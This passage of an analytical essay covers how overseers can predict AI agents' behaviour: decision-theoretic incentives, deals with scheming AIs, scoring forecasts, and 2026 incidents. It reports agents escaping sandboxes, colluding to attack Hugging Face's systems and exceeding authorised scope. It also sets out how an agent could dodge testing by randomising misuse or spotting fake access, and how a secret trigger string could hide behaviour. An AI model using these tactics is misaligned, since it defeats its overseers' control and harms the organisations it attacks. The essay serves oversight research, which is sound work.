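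The formula describes an agent that decides how to act before it learns whether it has access and then keeps to its decision. It also describes an agent that follows an updateless decision theory and so acts on the policy that looked best beforehand. An agent that reasons causally once it has access misuses that access however accurate the prediction is.

Such an agent might still want to bind itself before the overseer decides, because the commitment would then help to cause the prediction. A written promise not to misuse the account isn't enough if the agent can break it later. A lock that limits the account to approved suppliers would be enough, but with the lock in place the overseer hardly needs a prediction. The agent may also prefer to stay unbound. If g is 10,000 and the overseer is right 90% of the time, an unbound agent that plans to misuse the account has a 10% chance of getting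 10,100, for an expected value of 1,010, compared with 100 for accepting the lock. The overseer can remove this incentive by refusing access to any agent without the lock.

### An agent that might be the copy

Neal argues that a predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts to be almost perfect. On some views of consciousness, the simulated player would have the same experiences as the real one, so a player couldn't tell whether they were real or simulated. A simulated player who takes one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real player's box. Neal concludes that causal reasoning then also favours taking one box.

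Nobody can simulate a person like this, but an overseer can easily run a copy of an AI agent. Suppose it gives a copy what looks like real access, and grants the real agent access only if the copy complies. Let s be the probability that the agent assigns to being the copy. If it is the copy, complying gains the real agent at least V. If it is the real agent, complying costs g. So an agent that reasons causally complies when

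s × V > (1 − s) × g

With s at one half, the agent complies if g is 20 but may not if g is 10,000. The overseer could run more copies and require all of them to comply. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be any of the copies or the real agent, and expects the others to comply, more than 100 copies are enough to make it comply when g is 10,000.

This only works if the agent cares about what the real agent achieves and can't tell fake access from real access. The evidence on recognising tests suggests that the second condition may be hard to meet.

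Neal finds that if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, a player may do best by choosing at random. An agent's policy can exploit randomness in a similar way. Suppose g is 10,000 and the overseer tests one copy, using different random numbers from the real agent's. If the policy is to misuse the access in 49.5% of runs, the copy passes 50.5% of the time. The access is then worth 5,050 on average, so the policy is worth about 2,550 overall, compared with 100 for always complying. The overseer can remove this advantage by running at least 100 copies, or by giving the copy the same input and random numbers that the real agent will have.

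### Whether the decision depends on the agent

The overseer's accuracy combines two rates that can be very different. Let c be the probability that it grants access to an agent that would comply, and m the probability that it grants access to one that would misuse it. Complying is better for the agent when

c / m > 1 + g / V

If V is 100, complying agents must be more than 1.2 times as likely to get access as agents that would misuse it when g is 20, and more than 101 times as likely when g is 10,000. If 99% of agents would comply, an overseer that gives every agent access is right 99% of the time. But c and m are then both 1, so its predictions give no agent a reason to comply. m is also hard to measure, because the overseer can't observe whether an agent it denied access would have misused it.

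The main objection to relying on this kind of incentive is that the overseer's decision may not depend on what a particular agent will do. Suppose an overseer examines an unfamiliar model and thinks there is an even chance it would comply. The overseer grants access anyway because a competitor is about to release something worse. It would have done the same for a model that looked identical but was going to misuse the access. For this agent, c equals m, so even an agent that chooses its policy in advance does better by misusing the access.

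An overseer who judges most agents well might still have this problem with a very capable one. Such an agent benefits from looking trustworthy whether or not it is, and parts of it that nobody understands could determine what it does later. If people understood it well enough to confirm that it would keep a bargain, they might also be able to build an agent that behaves well without a bargain.

This is a strong objection to bargaining with an AI that could take control from humanity, but a weaker one to bargaining with an invoice agent that has a payment cap. The finance director can run thousands of copies of the agent, and needs to predict its behavior only slightly better than chance if misuse gains it little. The agent also has to believe that the overseer's decision depends on its conduct. According to Hoang's analysis, the agent has no evidential reason to comply if it thinks the overseer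 knows no more than it does about its future choices.

Another reply is that the overseer can make some of its decisions later. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes deals with AIs that secretly pursue their own aims, in which payment can wait until people have much better tools for understanding AI systems. If the developer has kept the right records, investigators could then find out whether the AI sabotaged its work or held back useful ideas. The payment would depend on what the AI actually did, even if nobody could tell at the time.

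Delay doesn't help an overseer who has to decide today whether to grant access. It also gives an AI little reason to cooperate if the AI wants its reward soon or expects to become powerful enough to take what it wants before anyone investigates. Redwood Research therefore focuses on early AIs with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

### Paying for what an AI would otherwise have done

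The main deal in that proposal is a donation to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research or report security holes it knows about. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer, in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, that the AI only has to act as if it can make deals. It doesn't need any inner experience for this to work.

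*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers several ways developers could decide how much to pay an AI. They could pay for labour, pay for results, negotiate an amount, or follow a "no regret" rule. Under this rule, if an AI chose to help a company without any agreement, the company repays it enough that it wouldn't regret having helped. Suppose two AIs report the same security hole, but only one wanted to escape and could have used the hole to do so. That AI gave up more by reporting it, so it gets more. The notes acknowledge that this seems unfair.

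Both this rule and *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* make payment depend on conduct that never occurred. The latter proposes compensating AIs that cooperated when defecting would have helped other AIs take over, which requires working out what defection would have achieved. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests saving the weights of past models, and ideally their prompts, so that investigators can rerun the models in realistic situations. If investigators can't reconstruct what an AI did, they could still pay it according to how willing it was to help on average.

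This is the same task as predicting an agent, but done later and with better tools. It has the same limits, and the AI may still recognise the reconstruction as a test.

The payer also needs to know what would have happened without the offer. Suppose the agent comes across 20 passwords a year, and the invoice company offers to pay $1,000 to a cause of the agent's choice for each one the agent reports. The offer costs at most $20,000 a year. If the agent would otherwise misuse 1 password in 20, at a loss of $50,000 each, the offer could prevent an expected loss of $50,000 a year. If it would otherwise misuse 1 in 1,000, the offer could prevent an expected loss of only $1,000 a year. The company can estimate how much the offer changes the rate of misuse by running copies of the agent with and without it.

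Paying only agents that would have misbehaved rewards an agent for appearing dangerous. Redwood Research still considers it plausible to limit payment to AIs that really are scheming and able to help, because others may ask for a deal without having anything to offer. It also sees a case for making deals with a wider range of AIs, partly to set a good precedent.

When payment is delayed, people are in the same position as the player in Newcomb's problem. They can keep the money once the AI has helped, so the AI has to predict whether they will pay. The *Notes* describe a case in which people sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources. If there is a 50% chance that they follow through, and the AI halves the value again because it can't fully trust the evidence, the offer is worth 12.5% of those resources. That might be enough to deter a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success,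 but not one with a much better chance. The *Notes* also roughly estimate that promising AIs 10% of a company's equity could reduce the risk of takeover by about 1% of its current level, or 0.1 percentage points.

Testing can make such promises less credible, because an agent that expects overseers to test it in invented situations may think an offer of payment is invented too. Redwood Research proposes that developers either never fake such offers or choose a phrase and always be honest with an AI when its prompt contains that phrase. It also discusses an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal its disagreement with its training. The experimenters kept their main commitments to the model, although the original prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained the model.

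### How language models respond

Whether any of this affects a particular agent depends on how it reasons, which its developers may not have chosen deliberately. In *A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems* (2024), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues asked language models both questions with a clear right answer and questions on which decision theorists disagree. More capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory. Anthropic found the same pattern in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, according to Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*

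These results concern what models favour when asked about decision theory. Kundu and colleagues instead had nine models choose an action in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players reason alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's, much as a choice of boxes is evidence about the prediction.

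The researchers model this with a number b, the probability that the other player would change its action in the same way. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5. If both are cooperating, a player who switches to defecting can expect b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5. This is more than 3 only if b is below 0.5, so neither player gains by switching when b is 0.5 or higher.

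In the experiment, the models received a similarity score between 0% and 100%, with ten trials at each level. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the models defected at 0% similarity and switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity, but in none at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

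The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly out of self-interest. They rarely mentioned the total benefit to both players. As the score rose, they argued more often that similar players would choose alike, doing so in up to 96% of cases. Many models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as them, and usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect.

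The models also responded to things other than the strength of the evidence. Three cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. The choice of test used to calculate the score made almost no difference, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. Telling an agent "we can predict you with 95% accuracy" might therefore change its behavior even if the claim is false, or have no effect even if the claim is true.

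The invoice company could test whether its own agent takes the prediction into account by describing the prediction and access rule in a simulation, varying the stated accuracy from 50% to 100%, and recording how often the agent misuses the access. A sharp drop in misuse at some level of accuracy would suggest that it does, but the level would be hard to interpret because the company doesn't know how much the agent values access or misuse. The company should also run the agent with no mention of prediction, since the announcement may itself discourage misuse. A prediction with 50% accuracy gives the agent no reason to comply, so if misuse falls as much at 50% as at 95%, compared with the runs that don't mention prediction, the agent is probably responding to the mention of oversight rather than the overseer's accuracy.

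## Scoring predictions and deciding on them

The invoice company should check whether it can predict what its agent will do before telling the agent, or its own board, that it can. It does this by writing down a forecast, running the agent and scoring the forecast against the result.

### Scoring a forecast

The forecast should answer a fully specified question, like the one about the old settings file, and give the number of runs. The company should preregister the forecast, because people who already know a result can easily persuade themselves that they expected it.

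Suppose two engineers forecast how often the agent will misuse a dummy password. One forecasts a rate of 0.01 and the other 0.001. In 1,000 runs, the agent misuses the password 8 times. The log-likelihood of a forecast f is the logarithm of the probability it gave to these results, run by run:

8 × log f + 992 × log(1 − f)

With natural logarithms, this is −46.8 for the forecast of 0.01 and −56.3 for 0.001. A higher score is better, so the first engineer did better. The difference of 9.4 means the results were about 12,600 times as probable under the first forecast as under the second. The best possible forecast, 0.008, would have scored −46.6.

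This rule rewards honest forecasts. An engineer who believes the true rate is r and forecasts f should expect a score per run of r × log f + (1 − r) × log(1 − f), which is highest when f equals r. Some rules that seem natural lack this property. Suppose the penalty for each run is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting misuse as 1 and restraint as 0. An engineer who believes the rate is 0.008 then expects an average penalty of 0.0159 for forecasting 0.008, but only 0.008 for forecasting zero.

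Squaring the gap, which gives the Brier score, means that forecasters again do best on average by reporting the probability they believe, but it hardly separates forecasts of rare events. In the example, the average penalties are 0.00794 for a forecast of 0.01, 0.00799 for 0.001 and 0.00800 for zero. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of zero scores minus infinity after a single misuse. An overseer has good reason to be that harsh with a forecaster who called a real danger impossible.

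A score is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score from repeating the previous version's rate. If the agent's previous version misused passwords at a rate of 0.007, repeating that figure would have scored −46.7, slightly better than the first engineer. If the old rate was 0.002, repeating it would have scored −51.7, and the engineer clearly knew something that the old rate didn't show. Overall, OpenAI's preregistered forecasts for GPT-5.4 scored worse than this kind of baseline.

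Small tests can't distinguish between forecasts of very low rates. If the agent misuses no passwords in 1,000 runs, a forecast of 1 in 10,000 scores −0.10 and a forecast of 1 in 100,000 scores −0.01. The scores are so close that they give almost no evidence for either forecast over the other.

### Judging developers by their predictions

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI proposed using a developer's predictions to judge how well it understands its model. In his example, a developer needs a licence to release a model and gives the regulator its test results. The regulator builds new tests of the same kind with more varied inputs and describes them in detail. The developer then predicts whether the model will succeed at each test, in a monitored setting where it can't run the tests. If only about half the predictions are right,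 the regulator might demand more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

Chan acknowledges that running more tests might be simpler. But a developer that can predict new results from old ones has some basis for extrapolating to situations it can't test, which a developer that has passed more tests may lack. Developers might also all predict badly, and then the scores wouldn't help a regulator tell them apart.

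Easy questions inflate a developer's score, just as they inflate an agent's score for predicting itself. If the model passes 95% of the tests, a developer who always predicts a pass is right 95% of the time. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size. The group would get the easy questions right too, so the developer would have to do better on the hard ones to outscore it.

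Alex Turner's *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023) proposed a much stricter test. Developers would have to predict the model's next-token probabilities on prompts chosen by a government, without running the model. They would pass if their average error, on a logarithmic scale, stayed within a fixed limit. They could get help from other AIs only if they could predict those equally well. Turner suggested that developers might have to pass at regular points during training before they could continue. After predicting a few hundred cases, they could run the model millions of times.

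He thought that even a tiny two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters would probably be too hard to predict this well. He also agreed that passing would show only that a model was predictable, since a developer might correctly predict that its model would cause harm.

Commenters on Turner's proposal described ways a developer could cheat. For example, it could train its model to behave very simply unless the prompt contained a secret string. The government wouldn't know the string, so it would test only the simple behaviour. Volkswagen did something similar with cars that reduced their emissions during official tests.

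Another commenter imagined a superintelligent AI that pretends to be an ordinary predictor of web text. Anyone good at predicting web text could predict the AI too, until it saw a good opportunity to act against its developers. Turner replied that the exact probabilities would probably reveal something about how the AI worked, though he didn't know how much. He also suggested requiring developers to predict the effects of edits to the model's activations, because knowing the statistics of web text wouldn't be enough for that.

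Turner first presented the test as sufficient for deploying a model, but he withdrew that claim within the year. In March 2024 he stopped endorsing the proposal because he no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training to protect its own aims. That is a reason to worry less about deceptive alignment, but it doesn't settle how much the test would show about a developer's understanding.

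The invoice company has a milder version of the same problem. Forecasting double payments accurately doesn't show that the company can forecast what the agent would do with a password. It can practise on cases closer to the dangerous one. For instance, it could use runs with a dummy key to the mail server to forecast how often the agent will misuse a dummy key to the payroll system. An accurate forecast would be some evidence that the company's methods carry over from one kind of unauthorised access to another, but they might still fail for a key that the agent believes is real.

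Since missing a danger usually does more harm than a false alarm, a regulator might want to penalise low forecasts more heavily than high ones. Chan warns that this could encourage developers to overestimate. If each misuse counted ten times in the log-likelihood, an engineer who believed the rate was 0.8% would get the best expected score by forecasting about 7.5%. Chan suggests also grading the developer's reasoning, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate. The invoice company has a simpler option. It can score forecasts with a rule that gives engineers the best expected score for reporting what they believe, and account for the harm from mistakes when it decides what the agent may do.

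### From a rate to a decision

Suppose the company forecasts that the agent will make a certain kind of mistake on 2 invoices in every 100,000. Over 2 million invoices, that means 40 expected cases a year, or 200 if the forecast is five times too low. Whether the difference matters depends on what each case costs. Suppose the agent saves the company $1 million a year before any losses from these mistakes:

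| Mistake | Cost per case | Loss with 40 cases | Loss with 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice twice, then recovering the money | $300 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Paying the wrong supplier | $10,000 | $400,000 | $2 million |
| Making an unauthorised payment with a password | $50,000 | $2 million | $10 million |

The agent is worth keeping on either figure if double payments are the only problem, but on neither if the mistake is misusing passwords. A better forecast would be most useful for payments to the wrong supplier, because there the decision depends on which figure is right. If there is a 10% chance that the true number is 200 and a 90% chance that it is 40, the company should expect 56 cases, costing $560,000. That is still less than the agent saves, but a company that couldn't survive a $2 million loss might reasonably decide against it.

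Average losses are a poor guide when a single mistake could be fatal. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 10 million chance per invoice of making a payment that would bankrupt the company. The expected number of such payments is 0.2 a year, but the chance of at least one is 18%. If the true rate is five times the forecast, that chance is 63%. To keep it below 1% a year, the company would need a rate of about 1 in 200 million, and establishing that rate would take roughly 600 million runs without such a payment.

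A company is unlikely to test its agent that much, so it has to limit the damage instead. If a payment cap means the company would lose $50,000 rather than go bankrupt, the expected loss at the original rate is $10,000 a year, and the company can tolerate a large error in its forecast.

The company should also decide in advance which results would stop it from using the agent. Otherwise, it may be tempted to relax its standards when a new version is late and the results are disappointing. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", a check that can prevent OpenAI's own staff from using a model.

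### What developers expected before the 2026 incidents

In 2026, agents in tests at OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to real organisations' systems without authorisation. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* describes three such incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models. According to the article, developers in some of the year's incidents had told the models they were in a simulation, but configuration errors let them reach the internet. So how a model acts when it believes it is being tested can matter in its own right, because that belief may be wrong.

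The most serious OpenAI incident happened in July, when agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had anticipated parts of this. For about a decade it had studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended, and it had isolated the agents to prevent uncontrolled internet access.

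OpenAI had not anticipated the combination of problems behind the Hugging Face incident, which its technical report attributes to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some tasks appeared impossible, the agents kept trying to solve them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their original goals. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI's existing results could therefore have helped it predict which tasks would cause trouble, although they wouldn't have shown what the agents would do.

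Even an expert who knew that the attack had happened misjudged what it involved. Ajeya Cotra was one of three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she lists five things she was wrong about when she started. She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately to get the answers to their tasks. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had worked together on the attack.

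Most of those 700 already had a way to get the answers. They were looking for information about the automatic scorer because they thought it would reject answers obtained by cheating. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this. To predict the attack, someone would have had to foresee that the agents would hold a false belief about their own test.

OpenAI also had warning signs. In late May, a team there saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an automatic alert led staff to the cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI later reviewed the models' reasoning during training and found that they had increasingly probed their surroundings and shared data with one another. This evidence may look clearer now than it would have at the time, because by the time of the review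 OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

OpenAI only later created a test of how often models break into systems outside their task during this evaluation. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. A forecast based on the products could therefore have predicted a rate 100 times too low for the agents in the July test.

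According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether the agent would have done something even worse in other circumstances. Investigators can't determine this from the record of the agent's actions alone.

OpenAI's improved safeguards didn't prevent another failure. The company restarted a large training run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out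 of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and training resumed on 1 October after OpenAI fixed them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Outsiders may not have a complete count of such incidents to use as a baseline. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of its agents but had publicly reported only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the claims are unproven and that the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. If the allegation is true, a baseline taken from the public reports would have been about a third of the actual number.

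### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. The model was also less likely than its predecessor to give up when a task became difficult. Mint describes this as a trade-off between making the model more persistent and stopping it from taking unauthorised actions.

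Persistence can make an agent with access to tools more likely both to do useful work and to cause serious harm. An overseer who looked only at how many tasks the model completed might have released it.

The UK's AI Security Institute had found a related problem in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, that model attacked software suppliers without authorisation in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests, did so in none. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that these tests left out OpenAI's usual safeguards and that the model may have recognised the simulation. The figures give reason for concern about the model's propensities, but they don't predict how often customers would see such attacks.

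GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the original report did not identify the evaluations. Without the failure rates and the limits OpenAI applied, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI set the limits before seeing the results.

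Shelving the model also means nobody will find out how it would have behaved with the public. The invoice company has the same problem whenever it rejects a new version of its agent. If it scores its forecasts only for the versions it accepts, it will discover some of the dangers it missed but none of its false alarms, and may become more cautious than necessary. It can reduce this bias by continuing to run some rejected versions in simulation, where their mistakes do no harm.

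Outside evaluators may be able to check more of OpenAI's forecasts. In November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to study its models and safeguards from inside, partly to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the evaluators and OpenAI each recorded forecasts before a test, the results would show which understood the model better.
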